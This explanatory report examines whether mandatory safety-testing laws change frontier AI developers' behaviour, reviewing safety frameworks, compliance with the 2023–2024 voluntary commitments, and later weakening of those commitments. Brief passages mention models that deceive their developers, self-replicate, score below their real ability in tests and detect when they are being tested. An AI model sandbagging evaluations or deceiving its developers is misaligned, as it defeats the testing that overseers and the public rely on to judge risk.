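# Do mandatory safety-testing rules change the behaviour of AI developers that had not adopted them voluntarily?

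## What the question asks and how it could be answered

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. Several companies that build these models test them for dangerous abilities before release, publish the results, and use them to decide whether and how to release the model. These practices together are the industry's safety-testing standard. The standard began as a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law requires and no regulator enforces. Since 2025, lawmakers in the European Union and California have begun to make parts of it mandatory.

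Some developers have not followed the early adopters. They test late, publish results with little detail, or neither test nor publish. A legal duty might make those firms do what the early adopters do, but so might bad publicity or liability. Liability is a firm's duty to pay for harm it caused, which courts decide after the harm has happened.

### What developers test for and what they publish

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The most common concerns are that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks, or automate AI research. Some developers also test whether a model could copy itself across servers, manipulate people on a large scale, or deceive the people who built it.

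The simplest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored questions or tasks. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for ways around the model's safeguards. An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a difficult task, typically by comparing novices who have the model with novices who do not.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what results it accepts, and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. A threshold is a test result or level of ability at which the framework requires a stated response. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives meaningful help to people with basic training who want to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At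 the higher "Critical" threshold, the safeguards must also be in place during development.

All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison describe safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability, but only nine set thresholds of this kind, and eight state conditions for halting development. Seven commit the developer to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, without which a dangerous model can look safe.

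A model card, or system card, is a document about one model that the developer publishes when it releases the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers now commonly use these documents to publish the results of pre-release tests, along with basic details about the model's training and limitations. Under California's law, the required version is called a transparency report, and a developer can publish a model card in its place.

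The first frontier AI safety framework appeared in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies by the time of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised at the summit to publish frameworks, four more joined later, and twelve had published by December 2025. Early adopters make it harder for others to refuse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that one firm's commitment is evidence against the claim that such commitments are impractical.

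Early adopters' frameworks also give lawmakers a text to work from. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its opening findings describe frameworks as an industry best practice and add that not all developers report enough (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Providers of general-purpose models may sign the EU Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the code also calls for a framework from signatories with the most advanced models.

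The twelve frameworks do not follow a single, settled standard. Stelling and colleagues scored them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would still score only 51%. A law that only requires firms to match the industry would therefore set a fairly low standard.

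### Laggards and their reasons

A laggard is a firm that has not adopted the standard, or has adopted it later or less thoroughly than its leading competitors. Such firms are not rare. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed thirty AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) and found no safety-framework documentation for ten of them. This is only a rough indication of how common laggards are, because some of the thirty come from companies that don't train frontier models, and a firm may test without publishing.

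Developers have different reasons for not adopting safety testing voluntarily. Some avoid it because of the cost. Testing takes staff and computing power, and a developer that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to a less careful rival. Others disagree about the risk. If managers believe their model could not help anyone build a weapon, they will see even a cheap test as a waste of money. Others lack the expertise. Testing for biological risk requires people who know biology and can judge the model's answers, and a company that has never employed such people cannot produce a credible test in a month, whatever the penalty.

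*Reducing the Risk of Policy Failure* (Parker, 2000), a study for the OECD, similarly sorts the causes of non-compliance into ignorance of the rule, unwillingness to comply and inability to comply. Cost and disagreement both belong under unwillingness. Ignorance is mostly a problem for small firms. Parker cites a 1994 evaluation in Norway in which 43% of top managers at smaller companies had never heard of a two-year-old regulation on health, safety and the environment, compared with 6% at large ones. Companies that train frontier models can afford lawyers, so ignorance is probably not a major cause of non-compliance among them.

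A penalty does not work equally well against all of these reasons for not testing. A large enough fine can outweigh the cost of testing, and it can make a sceptic comply without changing their mind, but it cannot supply missing expertise. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of half a decade of research, warns that where organisations lack capacity, compliance may turn into symbolic documentation that does little for real-world outcomes. But outsiders cannot tell from a missing model card which of these reasons explains it.

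### Four levels of change

A rule can change what a firm publishes, what tests it runs, what it does about the results, or how much harm its models cause.

Publishing is the easiest behaviour to observe. Amazon, Cohere and Naver, for example, all published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit. Testing takes more work. Before releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices, checked whether the model could automate steps in acquiring a pathogen, and measured its accuracy on a public set of biology questions.

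A developer acts on test results when a finding changes one of its decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several developers that applied stronger safeguards to new models in 2025 as a precaution. The developers announced either that the models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a model had crossed a threshold.

The last level is a reduction in actual harm, such as fewer cyberattacks in which criminals relied on a model or fewer people injured by a chatbot. Evidence at this level is limited, which the same report attributes partly to a lack of incident reporting and monitoring.

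Change at one level may not lead to change at the next. A firm can publish a framework but run few tests, or test thoroughly and release the model whatever the results. Even full compliance may not reduce harm because, as Parker notes, it achieves nothing if the rule prescribes the wrong remedy. This is a concern with AI testing because models have scored below their real ability in some experiments and increasingly detect when they are being tested.

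### When compliance pays

A simple calculation helps to show when a legal duty should matter. Let C be the cost of complying. A firm that cares only about money complies when

C < p × (F + R) + L

where p is the chance that someone finds and pursues a breach, F is the fine, R is the loss of reputation and sales that follows, and L is the damages that the firm expects to avoid by complying. L stands outside the bracket because an injured person can sue whether or not a regulator ever notices the breach. It is already an average: the reduction in the chance of paying, multiplied by the amount.

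The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources elsewhere.

In an invented example, proper testing would delay a release by one week, which would cost the firm $20 million. The fine for skipping it is $1 million, which is also the most that SB 53 allows for a single violation, and the chance of being caught is 0.5. If the firm faces no loss of reputation and no lawsuits, the expected penalty is $500,000, one-fortieth of the cost of waiting, so it releases on time without proper testing. It would do the same even if it were certain to be caught, because the $1 million fine is still far less than the $20 million cost of waiting.

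Reputation and liability can reverse this. The firm waits if half of R plus the whole of L exceeds $19.5 million. If L is zero, R must be above $39 million. A one-percentage-point cut in the risk of a $2 billion judgment is worth $20 million, which would be enough even if R were zero, provided the firm could pay the judgment. The table gives a few combinations, in millions of dollars, with the cost of complying fixed at 20 and the fine at 1.

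| Chance of detection (p) | Lost reputation and sales (R) | Damages avoided (L) | Expected cost of a breach | Does the firm comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.5 | 30 | 0 | 15.5 | No |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0 | 20.5 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 20.5 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 20.5 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 30 | 0 | 21.7 | Yes |

The last row differs from the second only in the chance of detection. A duty to publish makes it easy to notice when a firm has published nothing, so a law with a trivial fine could still work by exposing the firm to its customers and the press. A law can also lower C. If $15 million of the $20 million comes from losing customers to a faster rival, and the law makes the rival wait too, C falls to $5 million.

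Small fines should have the most effect where compliance is cheap. If the firm has already run its tests and only has to write them up, at a cost of $200,000, the expected fine of $500,000 is enough by itself to make compliance worthwhile. A lightly enforced law should therefore lead firms to produce more documents well before it leads them to delay any releases.

Real firms are less calculating than this type of model assumes. *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct* (Scholz 1997) explains that early versions assumed that firms are fully informed, laws are unambiguous, punishment is the main reason to comply, and agencies detect breaches as well as their resources allow. At least the assumption about clear laws looks doubtful for AI, since Stelling and colleagues find it legally unclear what would count as a violation of a firm's own framework under SB 53.

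Scholz also found that safety in American workplaces improved after inspectors imposed penalties, but that the size of the penalty made little difference. Scholz attributes this to inspections drawing managers' attention to dangers they had overlooked. If AI developers behave similarly, a duty to test could change the behaviour of a firm that had never looked for a problem, even if the fine were far below what the formula requires. It would have less effect on a firm that had looked and decided to go ahead.

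### Why cause is hard to establish

Suppose that a law takes effect and a laggard starts publishing test results. The law may not be the reason.

Laws often copy what leading developers already do, which makes their effect hard to measure. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. A California State Assembly analysis described the risk assessments in SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, in much the same terms. If a leading developer published model cards before a law and still publishes them afterwards, it is hard to know whether it would have stopped without the law.

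The possibility that developers will abandon voluntary commitments deserves more weight than it usually gets. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. If developers tend to weaken their voluntary commitments over time, a law that keeps a firm's practices unchanged has had an effect, but a before-and-after comparison would not show it.

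Timing also makes a law's effect hard to isolate. Firms prepare for laws, so their behaviour can change before the duty begins. Anthropic's compliance framework, which follows the wording of SB 53 closely in places, dates from December 2025, the month before the law took effect. A study that used that December as its baseline would miss that change. California's law also followed within months of the EU's code, published in 2025, and a company that operates in both places may write one policy to satisfy both.

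Another difficulty is that there are very few firms. If a new law covered two of six developers, and a study ranked all six by how much their testing improved, the two covered firms would take the top two places by luck alone one time in fifteen, or about 7%. That is more than the 5% that researchers customarily allow for chance, so even a perfect result would fall short of the usual standard of proof. Zhu had the same problem when comparing how firms announce revisions, because with eight pairs of documents, an eight-point difference could easily have arisen by chance.

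Better evidence would track firms from well before a law passes and compare those it covers with similar firms it does not. Suppose the number publishing test results rose from one to four among five lagging firms that the law covers, and from one to three among five comparable firms outside it. Two of the three covered firms that began publishing would probably have done so without the law. The comparison firms need to be close in size and ability, and even then the law may affect them indirectly. Brookings expects start-ups to adopt the same practices because customers and investors will ask for them, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it is.

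Someone other than the firm should also make the measurements. Zhu found that developers' own accounts failed to identify 64% of the material changes to their commitments on a strict reading, and 30% on a lenient one. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because a language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently. The method also covers only what firms write. To learn whether a developer ran its tests properly, or changed a release because of them, an outsider needs access to the company's records and staff. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that external assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks were still limited, with no standardised audits. It also concluded that it was too early to say in detail how the new laws would affect either practice or harm.

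## How well AI companies kept their promises of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024, most of the leading AI developers made voluntary safety commitments to governments. The two most important sets are the White House commitments, which companies first signed in July 2023, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. How well the developers kept these commitments gives a rough baseline for judging the laws that came later.

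### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the White House's voluntary AI commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

The companies made eight promises. They said they would red-team their models for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and share with each other and with governments what they learned about dangers. They would guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief could use them to run the model. They would also reward outsiders who reported flaws, and help users recognise AI-generated sound and images. Finally, they promised to report publicly on their models, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

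The promise to report publicly is the closest to what later laws require. It covered every major release more powerful than the state of the art at the time. The reports were to cover the model's limitations, the results of adversarial testing, and evaluations for dangerous capabilities as far as a company could responsibly disclose them (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

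The companies agreed to start acting on their promises immediately and to continue until regulation on the same issues came into force. But the White House set up no way to monitor them, so the public had no official way to find out which companies were complying.

### Scores for sixteen companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight promises down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. The researchers read model cards, papers, policies and blog posts, and used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. They did not count leaks, press reports or anything published after 31 December 2024.

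Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They disagreed on about one in four pairs, which is fairly high for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers blame this mainly on the vague wording of the promises.

Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, then Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off, whereas all the others had signed more than fifteen months before it.

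The companies did much better on some promises than on others. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also serves as marketing. They scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of them, including Meta, scored zero. Half scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented red-teaming across all the risks named in the commitment, and only those two had agreements that let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their models.

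The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that works on frontier AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with about 41% for the other ten companies. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September 2023 group, but this is largely the same finding, because six of the seven July signatories belong to the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, which suggests that signing early had little effect by itself, though one company is very little evidence.

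### What the scores leave out

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public document showing that the company had kept its promise, which does not prove that the company broke it. Only the promise on public reporting committed companies to publish anything. A company may have a good reason not to describe in detail how it secures its model weights, since the description could help a thief. The 17% therefore probably understates how well companies protect their weights, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much. Some of the zeros also belong to companies that mostly don't develop models and so have few weights to protect.

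Other scores are probably too high. Companies averaged 92% on the promise about AI-generated sound and images, but many got full marks because they make no audio or image models. Four of the 30 indicators cover this promise, so each of these companies gained 13 percentage points overall without doing anything. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct undermined those steps. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

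The study also has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show whether Anthropic red-teamed its models because it had promised to, or made the promise because it was already doing so. None of the 30 indicators covers whether a test result changed a release. The scores are mostly evidence of what companies published, with some indirect evidence about their testing.

### The Seoul commitments

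The sixteen companies that originally signed the Seoul commitments each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) is more specific than the White House list. Companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable, to explain how they would keep risks below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not. They also promised to explain how outsiders, including governments, took part in assessing the risks. They could withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or if its commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of releasing it. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models.

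Again, nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their promises. The British government, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, had received similar promises at its own summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, where four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to. When the magazine asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

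Outside groups instead checked whether companies had kept their promises. By March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline, METR counted twelve published frameworks, but two came from companies that had joined after the summit. The table sorts all twenty signatories using the lists in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Outcome | Original sixteen signatories | Companies that joined later |
|---|---|---|
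| Detailed policy before the summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | None |
| Framework published by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | Magic, Nvidia |
| Draft by early 2025, final version later that year | xAI | None |
| Related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Nothing published by December 2025 | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

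Nine of the original sixteen companies had finished a framework by the deadline or soon after, one was late, and six had not published one by the end of 2025. IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's list of companies without a framework was the same in December 2025 as at the start of the year, which suggests that any pressure from the deadline faded quickly afterwards.

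Two of the missing companies are well-known developers. Mistral is the leading French AI company, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is one of the main Chinese ones. Neither had published a framework by July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies. (The previous edition, from the Future of Life Institute (2025), had listed Z.ai's framework as published, but METR had not found one and the newer edition reversed the entry.)

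The institute, which campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, gave Mistral the lowest grade of the nine. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's argument that the index penalises open models like its own, which customers can adapt and equip with the safety controls they need. That may be a fair objection to the grade, but it does not explain the missing framework, since Meta also released open models and published a framework.

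### What the frameworks contain

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, was harsher than METR because it graded content as well as publication. Nine days after the deadline, it judged that ten of the sixteen companies had not fulfilled every part of the commitment, including Meta, even though Meta had published a framework. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-minus.

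These grades depend on one group's judgement, but the main parts of the promise can be checked more directly. In December 2025, METR recorded which elements each framework contained. Of the ten original signatories with a framework, eight set thresholds, while Cohere and Naver did not. Only six set thresholds and also gave conditions for halting both development and deployment, as the Seoul text requires: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By this count, six of the sixteen companies had put the central promise in writing, and some of them have weakened it since.

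A framework can contain all of these elements and still commit a company to very little. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks a median score of 18%. Their criteria go well beyond what the companies promised in Seoul, so a company could score low without having broken its promises.

Some of the low scores do concern things the companies promised, though. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Many of the thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable conditions. Most companies use phrases like "may consider" for important decisions such as whether to pause development, and it is often unclear who has the final say. It would be hard for a company to break a framework written like this, because almost any decision would be consistent with it.

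There is even less evidence that companies follow their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, but it bases this on the company's own survey answers. It lists OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks as still in progress.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

In the spring of 2025, two of the companies with the best records released models with a late safety report or none at all.

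Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing a model card, and described it as its most capable model yet. On 2 April a spokesperson told *Fortune* that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini gave a different reason, saying the company considered the release "experimental", according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI.

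Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". The company said it would publish a fuller report once per model family, when the final version came out. It published a longer report in late June.

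Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called Google's model card "meager". He suggested that it lacked test results because Google might have released the model before it finished testing, or might have finished and decided to withhold the results until the full launch. Outsiders could not tell whether Google had failed to test on time or had only failed to publish.

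In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of a breach of trust. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. It said that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), check its models for safety, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". But *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* reports that Google also told *TIME* it had given the institute the model only after releasing it to the public.

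Whether Google broke its promises depends on how strictly one reads them. Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for publishing a report, so read literally, even a report that comes three months late would meet them. Google has a weaker case on the promise to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, because in April it did not answer direct questions about whether government institutes had tested the model. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) lists the lawmakers' demands, which would have closed these gaps. They wanted Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, publish its evaluations on a fixed timetable, and name the outside testers and the dates of their tests.

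OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report for it. The company argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. It did publish a safety report for o3 and o4-mini when it released them the same week.

OpenAI's explanation fits the wording of the White House promise, which covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier. But Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found certain risks, though below the level at which it would have withheld the model. Without a report on GPT-4.1, outsiders could not tell whether the newer model had crossed that level. Under the promise's wording, a company can stop reporting on models that would have counted as frontier models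 a year earlier, even if they are no less dangerous.

OpenAI had also published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch, and critics faulted Meta's card for Llama 4, like Google's, for its brevity. The scores from Wang and colleagues do not reflect these lapses because the researchers had stopped collecting evidence a few months earlier.

### Did the promises change anything?

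On an optimistic reading, the promises persuaded many companies to publish something. Three companies had a detailed policy before the Seoul summit, and twelve had one within ten months after it. It is unlikely that so many companies independently decided to write the same kind of document just before the deadline for it. Among the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, five of the seven that signed have published a framework, while the two that never signed, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have not.

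That last comparison is weak, however, because DeepSeek and Alibaba are both Chinese, and so is Z.ai, which signed but published nothing. The difference may therefore depend more on where the companies are based than on whether they signed.

A more sceptical reading is that the promises mainly influenced companies that were already inclined to act. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum published a safety framework, compared with four of the ten other original Seoul signatories. If publication were unrelated to membership, the ten companies that published would include all six members only about one time in 38. Wang and colleagues similarly suspect that the earliest signatories of the White House promises already worked in ways that fitted those promises.

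Forum membership is an imperfect sign of prior inclination, though. The Forum began in the same month as the White House commitments, and Amazon and Meta joined it in the month of the Seoul summit. It has also published technical reports partly meant to help companies keep their commitments, so membership may have made some companies more willing or better able to comply. Several companies outside the Forum also published frameworks, including G42 of the United Arab Emirates, whose framework has thresholds and both kinds of halting conditions.

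The sceptical reading is more convincing about the content of the frameworks than about their existence. Cohere, for example, scored 43% on the White House promises, and its framework has no thresholds and received the lowest score from Stelling and colleagues. The Seoul deadline probably led Cohere to publish a document, but there is little sign that it led the company to adopt the standard. Neither reading covers the problem in the Gemini and GPT-4.1 episodes, where Google and OpenAI were among the most willing companies but still fell short when a new model was ready to launch.

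The promises made at the Seoul summit do not fully explain the new frameworks. The EU's duties for general-purpose models were due to begin in August 2025, six months after the deadline for publishing them, so companies that sold models in Europe had reason to expect that they would soon need something similar anyway. The voluntary period was never entirely free of legal pressure, so the promises alone probably had a somewhat smaller effect than the count of twelve suggests.

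The clearest evidence about the effect of reputation comes from the companies that published no safety framework. The omission was almost certain to be noticed, and METR, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute all drew attention to it. There was no fine, so a company had reason to publish only if the harm to its reputation would outweigh the expense of writing the document. That expense is small for a company that can afford to train large models, at least if the document is as vague as some of its competitors'. Mistral and Zhipu still did not publish one, so this kind of bad publicity must have done them very little harm.

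## Promises weakened or withdrawn in 2025 and 2026

Companies can rewrite the safety frameworks they publish. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached a dangerous limit. Because lawmakers draw on the leading companies' practices, these changes could affect what laws require of other companies.

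### Anthropic's pause rule before and after February 2026

The last version of Anthropic's framework before the change, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), set required safeguards for each threshold, called an AI Safety Level (ASL) Standard. For instance, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon needed the ASL-3 safeguards. These had to make the model hard to misuse and protect its weights from most thieves, though not from a state that specifically targeted the company.

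Anthropic promised that if the safeguards were not ready, it would first use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it could not do that, it would take the model out of service or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also compare any new model in training with the one that needed protection. If the new model was at least as capable, the company said, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

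A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, shows that this exception had become broader. The 2023 version allowed it only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe.

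Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to keep its ASL-3 safeguards, but it now only recommends protecting model weights against hackers working for a state, which the old policy required at its highest threshold for AI research.

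Anthropic weakened its commitments for future models but, as Williams and Freund point out, did not lower any safeguard it already had in place. Under the old policy, the company started from strict requirements and could relax them if competitors were careless. It now starts from weaker requirements and adds to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. The policy requires no delay when several developers are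 close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic says this situation is likely enough to prepare for, and it is also where the old promise would have been hardest to keep.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised more disclosure. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. If it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

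Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* three times in the 29 months before version 3.0, and four more times in the next four and a half months. The version of 8 July (Anthropic, 2026) still has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. Frequent revision makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to any particular promise, although it is reasonable in a fast-moving field.

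### The reasons for the change

Anthropic (2026) blamed the change on unclear test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards too demanding for one company. In biology, for example, Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low. But a long laboratory trial did not clearly show that the risk was high, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. Evidence like this is unlikely to persuade governments or competitors to stop. On safeguards, the think tank RAND has judged that its highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible".

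Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting at Anthropic, gave a franker account on the day of the change. Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required protections ready by then without a pause that might last years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company, which created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities".

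Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. He was defending his own work, so his account is not neutral, but a company has little reason to invent an admission like this one. The admission also suggests that the old promise had some force, because nobody would have felt pressure from a rule they expected the company to ignore. Unfortunately, the promise also put pressure on the test results, because a developer that judges its own models can keep a promise to pause by never finding that a model has crossed the line.

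The promise worked better where the company could meet it. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) without something very like the policy. Many teams had to cooperate to build filters into the product, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and make sure partners ran the same filters. This is one insider's judgement, but it is evidence that a voluntary commitment changed what a company did as well as what it published.

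### OpenAI's clause about competitors

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism almost immediately. The update also removed persuasion, such as the use of a model for political manipulation, from the risks that the framework covers.

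The full text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is stricter than the announcement's opening line suggests. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the competitor has done. It can then adjust its safeguards only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The table compares this clause with Anthropic's.

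| Policy | What a competitor does | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Develops or releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards for that type of risk | Confirm the facts, acknowledge the change, avoid a meaningful increase in risk, and stay more protective than the competitor |
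| Anthropic, 2026 | Stays close behind without a strong argument that its models are safe | Continue without the industry-wide safeguards | Explain the decision in a Risk Report, with approval from the board and trust if the comparison is a major reason |

The last of OpenAI's conditions would let it remove most of its safeguards if the competitor had almost none, because OpenAI would still be more protective. OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient for a release. The four conditions apply only to the clause on adjusting requirements, so a careless competitor could make a release look acceptable without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its standard.

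Companies can also weaken a promise by reinterpreting it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes two examples from February 2026 that the Midas Project found. In one, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as its first model with High cybersecurity ability. Critics said this rating required a report on safeguards against the model misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. OpenAI's safety framework does list the report under long-range autonomy, which gives the company's reading some support. But the requirement is worded to apply "if a model has High or Critical capabilities" and doesn't mention autonomy.

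The other example is an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when performance improves materially. When asked whether it had published any, Google pointed to its evaluation of the older model, and later added that it had run further tests before launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Google may well have done the testing, but outsiders had no results to check.

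### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute based its finding about the four companies on the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from model cards, research papers, benchmark results and other public material. It also surveyed the companies, and five responded.

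Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area against an absolute standard. They could weight the indicators as they wished, and the institute averaged their grades. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed. Axios notes that several prominent panelists share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Another panelist founded Encode, which advocates for AI regulation. A panel with different views might have given quite different grades.

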